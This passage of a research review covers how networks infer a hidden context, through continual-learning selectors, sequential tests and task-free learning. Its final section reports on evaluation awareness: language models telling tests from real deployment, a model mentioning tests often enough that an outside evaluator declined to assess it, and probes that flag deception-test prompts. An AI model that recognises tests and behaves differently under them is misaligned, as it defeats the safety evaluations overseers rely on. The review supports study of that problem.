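|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 contexts | 96.90 | 88.38 | 88.55 | 92.90 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-R, 10 contexts | 86.15 | 71.12 | 73.33 | 81.69 | 69.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds), 10 contexts | 89.81 | 88.10 | 86.99 | 87.79 | 89.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the usual version with three adapters scored 8.35 points lower than it did with the true context. Joint training would account for 4.00 of those points and sequential learning for the other 4.35. This division is rough because the joint network had a different capacity and training budget. Heidari and colleagues warn that joint training isn't an upper bound here, and on CUB-200 the version with one inferred adapter scored slightly higher than joint training.

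They also warn that the oracle gap mixes two effects, because the oracle is given the correct context and also uses one adapter at full strength, while the usual system blends three. Comparing the oracle with a one-adapter version of the system mostly removes the effect of blending. The gap is then 8.52 points on CIFAR-100, 15.03 on ImageNet-R and 1.71 on CUB-200. Blending helps on ImageNet-R, where the system often picks the wrong context, but hurts on CUB-200, where its first choice is usually good enough.

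As with FACET, the oracle's label doesn't rule out any classes, so the full loss from the missing label may be larger than these gaps.

More accurate context selection doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. On ImageNet-R with ten contexts, FACET and ContLoRA scored almost the same when given the true context. When they had to infer it, FACET identified the context less often but lost 5.72 points, while ContLoRA lost 12.82. FACET probably lost less because its answers depend less on the context.

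### Language models with a choice of experts

Researchers now use similar selectors in language models. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) describes a model with one LoRA expert for each task and a stored prototype of each task's text. The model activates the expert whose prototype is most similar to the new prompt. It computes the similarity using the original model so that later training doesn't shift the prototypes.

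Prompts can make this selection too easy. In *Beyond Routing Saturation*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that the wording of prompts in older benchmarks often reveals which dataset an input comes from. For example, prompts in one benchmark include the phrase "Reference OCR token:", which clearly identifies the dataset. The SAME system matched 99.76% of inputs to the right expert on one of these benchmarks.

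Yi and colleagues built a harder benchmark, FLEX, from 34 tasks. They gave datasets with similar kinds of questions the same outer wording, so that at least two datasets shared each format. When they restored distinctive endings to the prompts, selection became easy. FLEX therefore comes closer to testing diffuse cues, although some clues in the wording remain.

They tested four systems built on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. For each system, they kept the experts fixed and tried four other ways of choosing among them. One used an autoencoder for each task, as Expert Gate does. The table gives average scores over the 34 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

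| System | Original selector | Best replacement | True expert | Original loss | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 50.32 | 54.93 | 60.01 | 9.69 | 5.08 |
| SAME | 50.16 | 54.21 | 58.22 | 8.06 | 4.01 |
| PureLoRA | 54.60 | 56.14 | 60.04 | 5.44 | 3.90 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 44.39 | 44.65 | 45.28 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Better selectors recovered between 28% and 50% of the loss. These losses are much smaller than those on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison, partly because the label again doesn't rule out any answers and the prompt still contains the question. HiDe-LLaVA loses the least because only its top layer uses the selected expert, while its other layers average all the experts. It also gains the least from the true expert and has the lowest score in every column.

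When it is uncertain which expert fits an input, blending several can work better than choosing one. PureLoRA normally weights experts by how well each matches the input. When Yi and colleagues made it use only the best match, it scored 54.26. It scored 56.27 with a blend that favored strong matches more than the original blend did. The top-ranked expert was the same in both cases and was correct for 83.77% of inputs, so the difference came entirely from how much weight the other experts received.

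The damage from a wrong choice also depends on how similar the tasks are. Yi and colleagues forced PureLoRA to use the wrong expert in six of its most common confusions. In five cases this did worse than the usual blend, by as much as 45.06 points when an expert trained on one set of ImageNet classes had to classify another. In the sixth case, GQA, a set of questions about photographs, using the expert for a similar set, VQAv2, raised the score by 2.13 points.

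## Does the cost shrink as evidence accumulates?

Most of the selectors described so far choose a context from a single image or prompt, then start over with the next one. An agent on a long job, or a model in a long conversation, usually stays in one context and keeps getting new clues. If it retains them, it may eventually identify the context even if each clue is weak.

### How weak clues add up

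By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of context B against context A by its likelihood ratio, P(x | B) / P(x | A). If the observations are independent within each context, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log odds after n observations = log odds at the start + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | B) / P(xᵢ | A)].

For example, a cue that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the context it indicates by 9. If the contexts start out equally likely, two such cues that agree give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. Two cues that disagree cancel out and leave the odds even.

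A much weaker cue is a measurement that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in A, mean 0.5 in B, and standard deviation 1 in both. Its AUROC is about 0.64, and the best guess from one measurement is right 60% of the time. A measurement x adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the natural log odds of B. This contribution averages +0.125 in B and −0.125 in A, but its standard deviation is 0.5, four times as large, so one measurement is weak evidence. Over n measurements, the mean of the total moves away from zero in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so the total becomes more likely to favor the correct context.

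A rare context takes longer to recognise. If B accounts for only 1% of cases, its log odds start at −4.6, and it takes about 37 measurements from B, each adding 0.125, just to reach even odds.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A system can set the number of observations in advance, or it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) develops the second approach. After each observation, the test adds that observation's log likelihood ratio to a running total. It chooses B if the total reaches an upper threshold, chooses A if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

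For an error rate of 5% in both contexts, the thresholds are ±log(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives a formula for the average number of observations, which for our weak cue comes to

(0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) / 0.125 ≈ 21.

The numerator is the average total when the test stops, since it stops at the correct threshold 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time. The denominator is the average contribution of one observation. The formula assumes the total lands exactly on a threshold, but in practice it overshoots a little, so a test with these thresholds takes slightly longer and makes slightly fewer errors.

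The table compares this test with one that always takes the same number of observations.

| Error rate | Sequential test, average observations | Fixed number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 27 |
| 5% | 21 | 44 |
| 1% | 36 | 87 |
| 0.1% | 55 | 153 |

The sequential test saves about half the observations or more because it stops early when the evidence is clear. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. A different selector therefore couldn't do better with this cue alone, but a better cue would help a lot. Doubling the distance between the two means cuts the average for a 5% error rate from 21 observations to about 5, while halving it raises the average to about 85.

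### Clues that share a cause

These figures depend on the observations being independent within each context, and clues from one conversation often aren't. For example, if the clues come from a user's writing style and this user happens to write like people in the other context, every message will mislead in the same way, and reading more messages won't correct the mistake. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the formula for the average number of observations no longer holds in such cases.

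A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that, within each context, every pair of measurements has the same correlation ρ. Then n measurements contain as much information about the context as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand measurements are worth less than ten independent ones. The next table applies this to the weak cue, with a fixed number of measurements.

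| Correlation | Most independent measurements they can be worth | Lowest possible error rate | Measurements needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.6% | 76 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3.9% | 317 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.2% | impossible |
| 0.1 | 10 | 21.5% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 | 36.2% | impossible |

A system that treats such clues as independent will also be far too confident. With a correlation of 0.1, adding up the evidence from 100 measurements this way gives average log odds of 12.5 in favour of the correct context, or odds of over 250,000 to 1. Yet the total points to the wrong context about 22% of the time. A system that allowed for the correlation would avoid this, but its log odds would level off at an average of 1.25 in favour of the correct context, so Wald's test with thresholds of ±2.94 might never stop.

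Assuming that every pair of clues is equally correlated is pessimistic. If the correlation fades as clues get farther apart, evidence keeps accumulating, but more slowly than it would from independent clues. A clue of a different kind, with different sources of error, can also help more than many further clues of the same kind.

### Inferring the task from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied how quickly this removes uncertainty about the type of task. They split a model's error into the gap between its predictions and those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which more training can reduce, and the ideal predictor's own error, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

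In their main experiment, each task was a function that turned five input numbers into one output. Half the tasks came from a linear family, y = w·x plus noise, and half from a non-linear family, y = w·tanh(x) plus noise, where tanh flattens large values. Each prompt had its own weights w. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 12.8 million prompts with up to 15 worked examples each. They then compared it with two Bayesian predictors:

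- The mixture predictor isn't told the family. It works out the probability of each family from the examples and averages the two families' predictions accordingly.
- The oracle predictor is told the family, but still has to estimate the weights from the examples.

The gap between the two predictors is the cost of the missing label. It was nearly gone after three or four examples, and the transformer's predictions stayed close to the mixture predictor's throughout.

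The families were easier to tell apart than the labels "linear" and "non-linear" suggest. Wakayama and Suzuki drew the linear family's weights from around +3 and the non-linear family's from around −3, so outputs tended to rise with the inputs in the linear family and fall in the non-linear one. A predictor can detect that difference without detecting any curvature. Families with the same average weights would probably have taken longer to identify.

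A harder experiment added a third family and varied the noise. The table gives the probability that the mixture predictor still assigned to the wrong families, and how much its mean squared error exceeded the oracle's.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Wrong families, 3 examples | Wrong families, 5 examples | Extra error, 1 example | Extra error, 3 examples | Extra error, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
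| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.10% | 13.96 | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 0.25% | 17.96 | 0.77 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 0.54% | 16.30 | 0.54 | 0.003 |

More noise made the family harder to identify but didn't consistently increase the extra error. After five examples, the extra error was smallest at the highest noise level, though the differences were small enough that a few badly misjudged prompts could account for them.

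Having to infer the family can still add a lot of error relative to the oracle's. At the lowest noise level, the oracle's error after five examples was 0.013, compared with 0.109 for the mixture predictor and 0.156 for the transformer. The mixture predictor's error was about eight times the oracle's, even though almost no uncertainty about the family remained, because a predictor given the family can be almost perfect by then.

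Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that the error due to uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of families, provided the families stay equally distinct. The proof assumes that each new example, whatever came before it, adds on average at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong family. Clues with a shared cause, as in the equal-correlation model, violate this assumption because each one adds less evidence than the last.

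The examples in these prompts included the correct outputs. The inputs had the same distribution in every family, so only the outputs could identify the family. An agent that gets no feedback on its answers would have to rely on other evidence, and may learn about its context much more slowly.

### Identifying a whole batch

Continual-learning systems can also combine evidence when several inputs come from the same context. *iTAML* (Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that receives a batch of images and assumes they all belong to one task. For each image, the system records the highest class score within each task. It averages each task's scores over the batch and picks the task with the highest average. It then takes one training step on stored images from that task and classifies each image in the batch among that task's classes.

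On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and batches of 20 images, iTAML identified the task over 95% of the time and classified 77.79% of images correctly. Giving it the task label would probably have added at most about four points. Kim and colleagues report that iTAML's accuracy is only 33.5% when it receives one image at a time. They give this figure in a footnote without describing the run, so the 44-point drop is a rough guide to how much the batches helped.

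Rajasegaran and colleagues present iTAML's result as a gain of 21.3 points over the best earlier method. Methods such as EWC classify each image separately, so comparisons with them partly measure the value of the extra evidence iTAML uses. Kim and colleagues left iTAML out of their comparison for this reason, and call its assumption impractical because test images usually arrive one by one. This objection is fair for an image benchmark, but less so for an agent that stays in the same context for hours.

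Rajasegaran and colleagues calculated that iTAML needed 17 images to identify the task with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only 3 on MS-Celeb, a large collection of celebrity faces. Measured accuracy was close to 95% with these batch sizes. However, their calculation counts a task as identified once it receives more than an equal share of the images. With 17 images and ten tasks, three images are enough, even though another task could receive four. The measured accuracy is therefore better evidence than the calculation.

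The batches also made the task unusually easy to infer. Images drawn at random from a task are independent evidence, unlike successive messages from one user, and the experimenters ensured that no batch mixed tasks. If 12 images came from one task and 8 from another, iTAML would assign all 20 to the same task and misclassify at least 8.

### The cost that remains

A system may make mistakes before it identifies its context. Suppose it gets one independent measurement of the weak cue before each action and follows the policy of the more probable context, and that the two policies always differ. On average, it will make about 4.5 mistakes in its first 20 actions, an error rate of 23%. Over 1,000 actions, it will make only about 7.8 mistakes, or 0.8%, nearly all of them in the first hundred actions. The total number of mistakes levels off, so the average error rate falls as the interaction gets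 longer. If the policies differ on only 5% of inputs, the total over 1,000 actions falls to about 0.4 mistakes.

The system must infer the task again whenever the context changes without warning, or when a new conversation begins and it remembers nothing from the last one. The total cost of inference can therefore be much higher across many short conversations than in one long one. Later evidence also can't undo an irreversible early action.

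Waiting avoids some early mistakes but delays action. With Wald's test and a 5% error rate, the system would wait for 21 measurements on average before acting, and sometimes much longer. If it then committed to its choice for the rest of the 1,000 steps, 5% of the time it would have chosen the wrong task and would make a mistake on every remaining step. This averages to about 49 mistakes, six times as many as if it had acted from the start and kept updating. Waiting makes more sense if the system keeps collecting evidence afterwards, or if it only needs to postpone a few important actions.

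A system may also be able to look for evidence instead of waiting for it, for example by checking whether a file or an account is real. In the 1,000-step example, a check that settled the question would prevent about 8 mistakes if made at the start, but only about 3 after 20 actions. The check takes time and effort and may have side effects, so it is worth making only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm. It is worth much more when the ordinary clues are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the error rate without the check never falls below 21.5%, so the system would make at least 215 mistakes on average over the same 1,000 actions.

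## What if the label is missing during training as well?

Most of the networks described so far had the context label during training, even if they lacked it at test time. The label determined when EWC measured the importance of each weight, which mask the gate switched on and which adapter received an update. Without it, the learner has to discover that its data come from several contexts, decide where one ends and the next begins, and apply each update to the right parameters.

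Choosing the wrong context at test time usually spoils one answer, but in training it changes the weights, so the mistake lasts longer and can damage what the network learned before. A learner that merges two contexts may end up with a compromise that suits neither, while one that splits a single context in two has less data for each part.

### A stream with no marked boundaries

In their 2022 paper, van de Ven and colleagues describe such data by separating the set of contexts from the stream in which the learner meets them. The stream consists of a series of experiences, such as batches of images. They write observation i of experience t as

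eₜ[i] ~ Σ_c p_c^(t,i) D_c,

where D_c is the distribution of data in context c, and p_c^(t,i) is the probability that this observation comes from that context. The contexts stay fixed, and only the probabilities change over time.

In ordinary Split MNIST, each context's probability is always 0 or 1, and the context changes four times. But suppose a camera records 1,000 images around dusk, and the probability of a night image rises steadily from 0 to 1. Image 300 then has a 30% chance of coming from the night context, and there is no single image at which day changes to night. The same formula also describes streams that return to an earlier context. For contexts that vary continuously, such as digits rotated by any angle, an integral replaces the sum.

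The learner observes only the data, not the probabilities or the distributions. If each observation were always equally likely to come from A or B, the stream would look exactly like one from a single context containing both kinds of data. The order would provide no clue, so the learner could separate A from B only by assuming something about what a context looks like, for example that its images form a tight cluster.

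### Detecting a change from the loss

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, use the learner's own errors to decide when to protect its weights. They start from Memory Aware Synapses, a stabilisation method like EWC that measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes slightly. The original method updates these importance values at the end of each task. The new version has to find suitable moments itself:

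1. The system tracks the mean and spread of its most recent losses. In the face-recognition experiments, it used the last five.
2. When both fall below set thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau. The system updates the importance values and records the mean and standard deviation of the losses on that plateau.
3. It then waits for a peak, which occurs when the recent mean exceeds the old mean by more than one old standard deviation. After a plateau with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a recent mean above 0.25 counts as a peak.
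4. After a peak, the system starts looking for the next plateau.

The system also keeps a small buffer of the examples with the highest losses. It trains on them again and uses them to estimate importance, because the last few examples in a stream may be unrepresentative.

In one test, a network learned to recognise actors by watching six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in order. An annotator indicated only whether two consecutive sequences of a face showed the same person. Without protection for important weights, accuracy rose at first but started to fall after the third episode. When those weights were protected, accuracy kept improving and ended up equal to that of a network that saw the same material once in shuffled order. A network that made several passes over the shuffled material did only 8% better.

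Aljundi and colleagues found that the protection can slow learning when new data are more informative than old data, and that it helps less when the stream is already well mixed. The thresholds also need tuning, which the researchers did on the first episode.

A rise in loss is only indirect evidence of a new context. A difficult batch from the old context can also cause one, while a new context that the network already handles well may not. If the data drift slowly enough for the network to keep up, the loss may never peak, and the system won't update its importance values. The method also doesn't identify which context has arrived. That matters little for faces, because one set of features can serve every episode, but a system that needs opposite actions in two contexts would still need a selector.

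Another approach works without looking for task boundaries. In *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2023) let only the most active units in each layer learn from an example. Connections within the layer learn which units should be active together, so different inputs gradually come to use different groups. They report results on Split MNIST similar to those of EWC and SI, which need to know the boundaries. EWC and SI are weak baselines here, because without a test-time label they did only slightly better than an unprotected network in the 2022 comparison.

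### Adding an expert when none fits

*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) presents CN-DPM, a system that is meant to recover the contexts themselves. It builds a collection of experts during training. Each expert has a classifier, which predicts the answer y from the input x, and a density model, which estimates how probable x is among the data the expert has learned.

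For each training example, the system calculates a score for every existing expert k:

score_k = N_k × P_k(y | x) × P_k(x),

where N_k is the amount of data already assigned to the expert. It compares these scores with the score for a possible new expert, which is a constant α times the probability that an untrained expert gives to the example. This comparison comes from the Dirichlet process, a statistical model for sorting data into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance.

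Suppose two experts have learned 3,000 and 1,000 examples, α is 100, and an untrained expert gives every example a probability of 0.0001. The score for a new expert is 0.01. If the first expert gives an example a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.000001, their scores are 3 and 0.001, so almost the whole update goes to the first expert. If both give the next example a probability of 0.000001, they score 0.003 and 0.001, so the new expert has the highest score.

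One example isn't enough to train a neural network, so the system places it in a short-term memory, which holds 500 or 1,000 examples in the classification experiments. When the memory is full, the system trains a new expert on its contents and empties it. This assumes that everything in the memory comes from the same context, which works when contexts arrive in long blocks. During a gradual transition, the memory could contain examples from two contexts.

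At test time, CN-DPM can weight its experts only by N_k and P_k(x), but during training it can also use the correct answer. In Split MNIST, an expert that has learned only 0 and 1 should give the answer 2 a low probability, which helps to show that the context has changed. By default, the answers have little influence because density estimates vary over a much wider range than classifier probabilities, so Lee and colleagues adjust the scale to give the answers more weight.

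The table compares CN-DPM with ordinary training and with replay of stored examples. The last two columns show ordinary training on shuffled data. All figures are accuracy in per cent. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Benchmark | No protection | Replay | CN-DPM | Shuffled, one pass | Shuffled, many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 contexts | 19.43 | 85.69 | 93.23 | 96.18 | 98.63 |
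| MNIST, then SVHN | 83.35 | 94.12 | 94.46 | 95.24 | 96.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | 18.08 | 44.00 | 45.21 | 62.79 | 93.17 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 contexts | 2.43 | 10.01 | 20.10 | 20.46 | 73.80 |

CN-DPM trained on the data only once, so it is fairer to compare it with a network trained for one pass over shuffled data. It almost matched that network on CIFAR-100, but it used 19.2 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the other networks.

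Lee and colleagues measured the classifiers and the selector separately. On CIFAR-10, each classifier averaged 88.20% on its own context, both just after learning it and at the end of training, so there was no measurable forgetting. But the selector, which relies on density models, identified the right context for only 48.18% of images. If the two errors were independent, overall accuracy would be about 42%, close to the 45.21% in the table. On CIFAR-100, the classifiers averaged 55.24% at the end of training and the selector 31.14%. Selection still limited accuracy the most, even though the contexts there were natural groups of similar classes instead of random ones.

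These figures mainly measure how much performance drops when the label is missing at test time. Isolating the further drop from withholding it in training requires training the same system with and without it. For supermasks on permuted MNIST, where the pixel permutations are easy to tell apart, that further drop was close to zero.

CN-DPM wasn't given a context label for each example, but it did have some help inferring the number of contexts. Lee and colleagues adjusted α so that the system created five experts for Split MNIST and CIFAR-10, two for MNIST followed by SVHN, and 20 for CIFAR-100, matching the number of contexts in each benchmark.

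### A blurred label

A label that lags behind the current task falls between a clear label and none at all. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* studies this case with two tasks based on an experiment with people. Participants saw one of two gardens, then decided whether to plant a tree there. In one garden, only the tree's leafiness affected the reward, and in the other, only its branchiness. For the network, the researchers replaced the trees with images of a blob at one of 25 positions on a grid. The blob's horizontal position mattered in one task and its vertical position in the other.

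Two input units signalled the task, but the signal carried over from earlier trials:

signalₜ = (1 − a) × cueₜ + a × signalₜ₋₁.

A higher value of a makes the signal slower to change. If a is 0.8 and the task switches after a long block, the signal on the first new trial still gives the old task a weight of 0.8, and the new task has the larger weight only from the fourth trial. Three trials with the wrong task ahead hardly matter in a long block, but when the two tasks come in random order, the signal gives the wrong task more weight on nearly a quarter of trials.

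With interleaved training, accuracy fell as a increased. The network increasingly used a diagonal boundary that combined the horizontal and vertical positions, instead of learning one rule for each task. This worked well when both tasks required the same response and badly when they required different ones.

The diagonal is the best rule for a network that ignores the task. Of the 25 positions, 20 have a correct response in each task, because the middle value of the relevant dimension gives no reward or penalty. The diagonal gets 14 of these right and 2 wrong, and the other 4 lie on the boundary. Guessing on those 4 gives an average accuracy of 80%. A network with a clear signal can reach 100%, so a signal too blurred to use would lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

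Blurring alone doesn't prevent forgetting when the tasks come in blocks. The researchers therefore added a Hebbian step after each ordinary update, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. They used a version called Oja's rule:

Δw = ηy(x − wy),

where x is the vector of inputs to a unit, w holds the corresponding weights, y is the unit's output and η sets the size of the step. The second term stops the weights from growing without limit.

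Over many steps, Oja's rule aligns the weights with the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the blob experiment, that direction was the difference between the two task signals. The weights from the two signals to the same hidden unit therefore took opposite signs, so one task switched the unit on and the other switched it off. This gating emerged without anyone assigning units to tasks, and the network no longer forgot the first task after learning the second.

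This success depended on the task signal being the largest source of variation. That was no longer true in a separate simulation with images of trees, so the researchers had to apply the Hebbian step only to connections from the task units, which in effect identified the context signal for the network. The learning rates also needed careful balancing, and longer training blocks caused more forgetting.

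People who trained on the tasks in blocks were more accurate on a later interleaved test than people who trained with the tasks interleaved (p = 0.022). An ordinary network showed the opposite pattern, but a network with both the lagging signal and the Hebbian step reproduced the main human result. Both the people and this network made errors after interleaved training mainly because they had learned the boundary at the wrong angle. A lagging task signal is therefore a plausible explanation of the human result, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

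The researchers suggest that a lagging signal could also protect performance when individual cues are noisy but tasks last a long time. Averaging combines weak evidence within a context, but it also carries old evidence into the next context.

### When a missing label blocks learning

A context label can be essential for learning a task even if it doesn't help in performing the task afterwards. Suppose a robot must press six buttons in the right order, choosing from ten at each step, and gets a reward only if the whole sequence is correct. After each press, a lamp turns green or red. A hidden context determines, separately for each step, whether green means that every press so far was correct or that at least one was wrong. Each attempt uses one of the 64 possible contexts at random.

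Whatever the robot presses, the lamp is green half the time, so without the label the robot learns nothing from it. The robot must then search a million possible sequences, which takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If the robot learns the context after each attempt, it can work out what each lamp signal meant. It then finds the first button within ten attempts, the second within another ten, and the whole sequence within 60. Adding a seventh step would make the search without the label ten times longer, but would add at most ten attempts when the robot learns the context afterward.

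Once the robot knows the sequence, it no longer needs the label, because the same buttons work in every context. By the formula for the lowest possible loss, I(Y;T|X), the missing label adds no loss at test time. The formula doesn't account for the training needed to find the right policy.

In a latent Markov decision process, each attempt takes place in one of several environments, and the learner isn't told which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) gives guarantees on how much reward a learner loses in these problems, along with a lower bound. The button example is an extreme case, designed so that the lamp is useless without the label. Real contexts usually leave more evidence in the data, such as the rise in loss that Aljundi and colleagues use.

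### The experimenter's choice of boundaries

Asking a learner to discover the contexts assumes that there is a correct way to divide the stream. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, object that a stream has no predetermined tasks. The same behaviour could count as locomotion, running or extending a leg. Even methods that find boundaries automatically need a criterion from the experimenter, such as the loss thresholds of Aljundi and colleagues or the constant α in CN-DPM, and different criteria produce different boundaries.

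Korte and colleagues tested how much the division matters by training a small "student" network to copy a "teacher" network whose weights changed gradually along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total at 10,000 training examples. With finer divisions, the student did worse on parts of the path that differed most from the final task, but better on parts that resembled it, even if it had learned them much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of errors, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's position and how well the student retained it.

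However, the experiment changed the training data as well as the position of the boundaries. With five tasks, the student saw 2,000 examples from each of five points on the path, and with 50 tasks it saw 200 from each of 50 points. The results show that a benchmark's design affects what a network retains, but they don't show that relabelling identical data would have the same effect.

Korte and colleagues predict that moving the task boundaries should not change the network's accuracy on each example if the learning procedure never uses them. Measures of forgetting could still change, because they compare performance on segments that the experimenter chose. Moving the boundaries may also affect learning with methods such as EWC and replay, since a boundary can determine when they protect weights or which examples they store.

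Evidence from a real stream supports the broader objection. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that changing only how a time-series stream was split altered forecasting error and forgetting for every method tested. Korte and colleagues also cite a study of a knowledge graph (a network of facts) in which grouping facts by type of relation produced about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting than grouping them at random.

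This choice also affects how much accuracy drops without the label. In the 2022 comparison, joint training classified 49.78% of CIFAR-100 images correctly without a label. With ten contexts, the drop was 29 points. If all 100 classes formed one context, the label would add no information, and the drop would be zero. If every class were its own context, the label would identify the class, and the drop would be 50.22 points. The images are the same in all three cases, and none of the difference comes from forgetting. Korte and colleagues note that researchers have run Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, so drops reported in different papers may not be comparable.

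A learner trained without labels may not divide its data into testing and deployment, even though that division has a clear practical meaning for developers. It could instead group inputs by language, subject or available tools, and each group could contain both tests and real use. Researchers who train a model to change its behaviour in response to world events avoid this problem because they choose the division themselves and build it into the training data.

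## How well do language models recognise deployment?

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, although this was rarely a goal of their training. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has already interfered with safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested.

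### Sorting transcripts

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators did slightly better on the chat transcripts, reaching 0.819, compared with 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.760 for GPT-4.1.

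*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer models and newer transcripts, 413 from benchmarks and 333 from real use. Each of twelve models reads the transcripts and answers up to five questions about each one, such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure a model's performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each of the twelve models, because one fixed set lowered AUROC by up to 0.08.

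| Judges | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78–0.81 |

Newer models did better in all three commercial families, although the oldest Claude judge is also the smallest. The newest judges date from March 2026, so later models may do better still.

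Part of the score may come from distinguishing chats from agentic transcripts rather than from recognising tests. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would therefore get an AUROC of about 0.60.

The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. In one experiment, six judges scored real coding sessions that involved six models. The average score was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 with GPT models and 0.60 with Gemini models. Li and colleagues trace most of this difference to the style of the replies, not to what the users asked for. Correcting for it raised the commercial judges' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

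These averages also mean that the judges called real work a test in about half of their answers. AUROC doesn't show this because it measures only ranking. The questions may have made the judges more likely to call something a test, but a model that acted on such answers would treat much of its real work as a test.

Actual tests scored much higher. Li and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none had an average score below 0.83. Petri, in which one model acts as an auditor and examines another's behaviour, was the hardest to recognise. For Petri, 97% of Gemini's answers and 91% of Claude's indicated a test, compared with 62% of GPT-5.4's.

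GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the question. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, it always said that the task came from a benchmark but never said that the motivation was to measure performance. One spreadsheet task included a notice that the final message would also be graded. Claude and Gemini treated the notice as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work involves reviews too. The notice is a diffuse cue because it is more common in tests but could occur in either context.

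The judges read whole transcripts and were asked directly, whereas a model in use may have to think of the question unprompted, perhaps after a single message. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, provided the judges answer honestly. The rate at which models mention tests without being asked gives a lower limit. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they may have noticed them more often.

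### Reading the context from activations

Asking a model whether it is in a test can itself suggest that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided the question by examining activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. They used linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In a simple version, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over examples of each context and subtracts:

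v = average for tests − average for deployment.

The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product of its activations with v. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), so the score would depend only on the first activation.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. On short texts from tests and real use, the best two reached AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The researchers then applied the second-best probe to four sets of prompts from deception tests. It classed all of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those involving role-play. It classed only 37% of the fourth set as test-like, perhaps because those prompts are short and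 resemble real situations.

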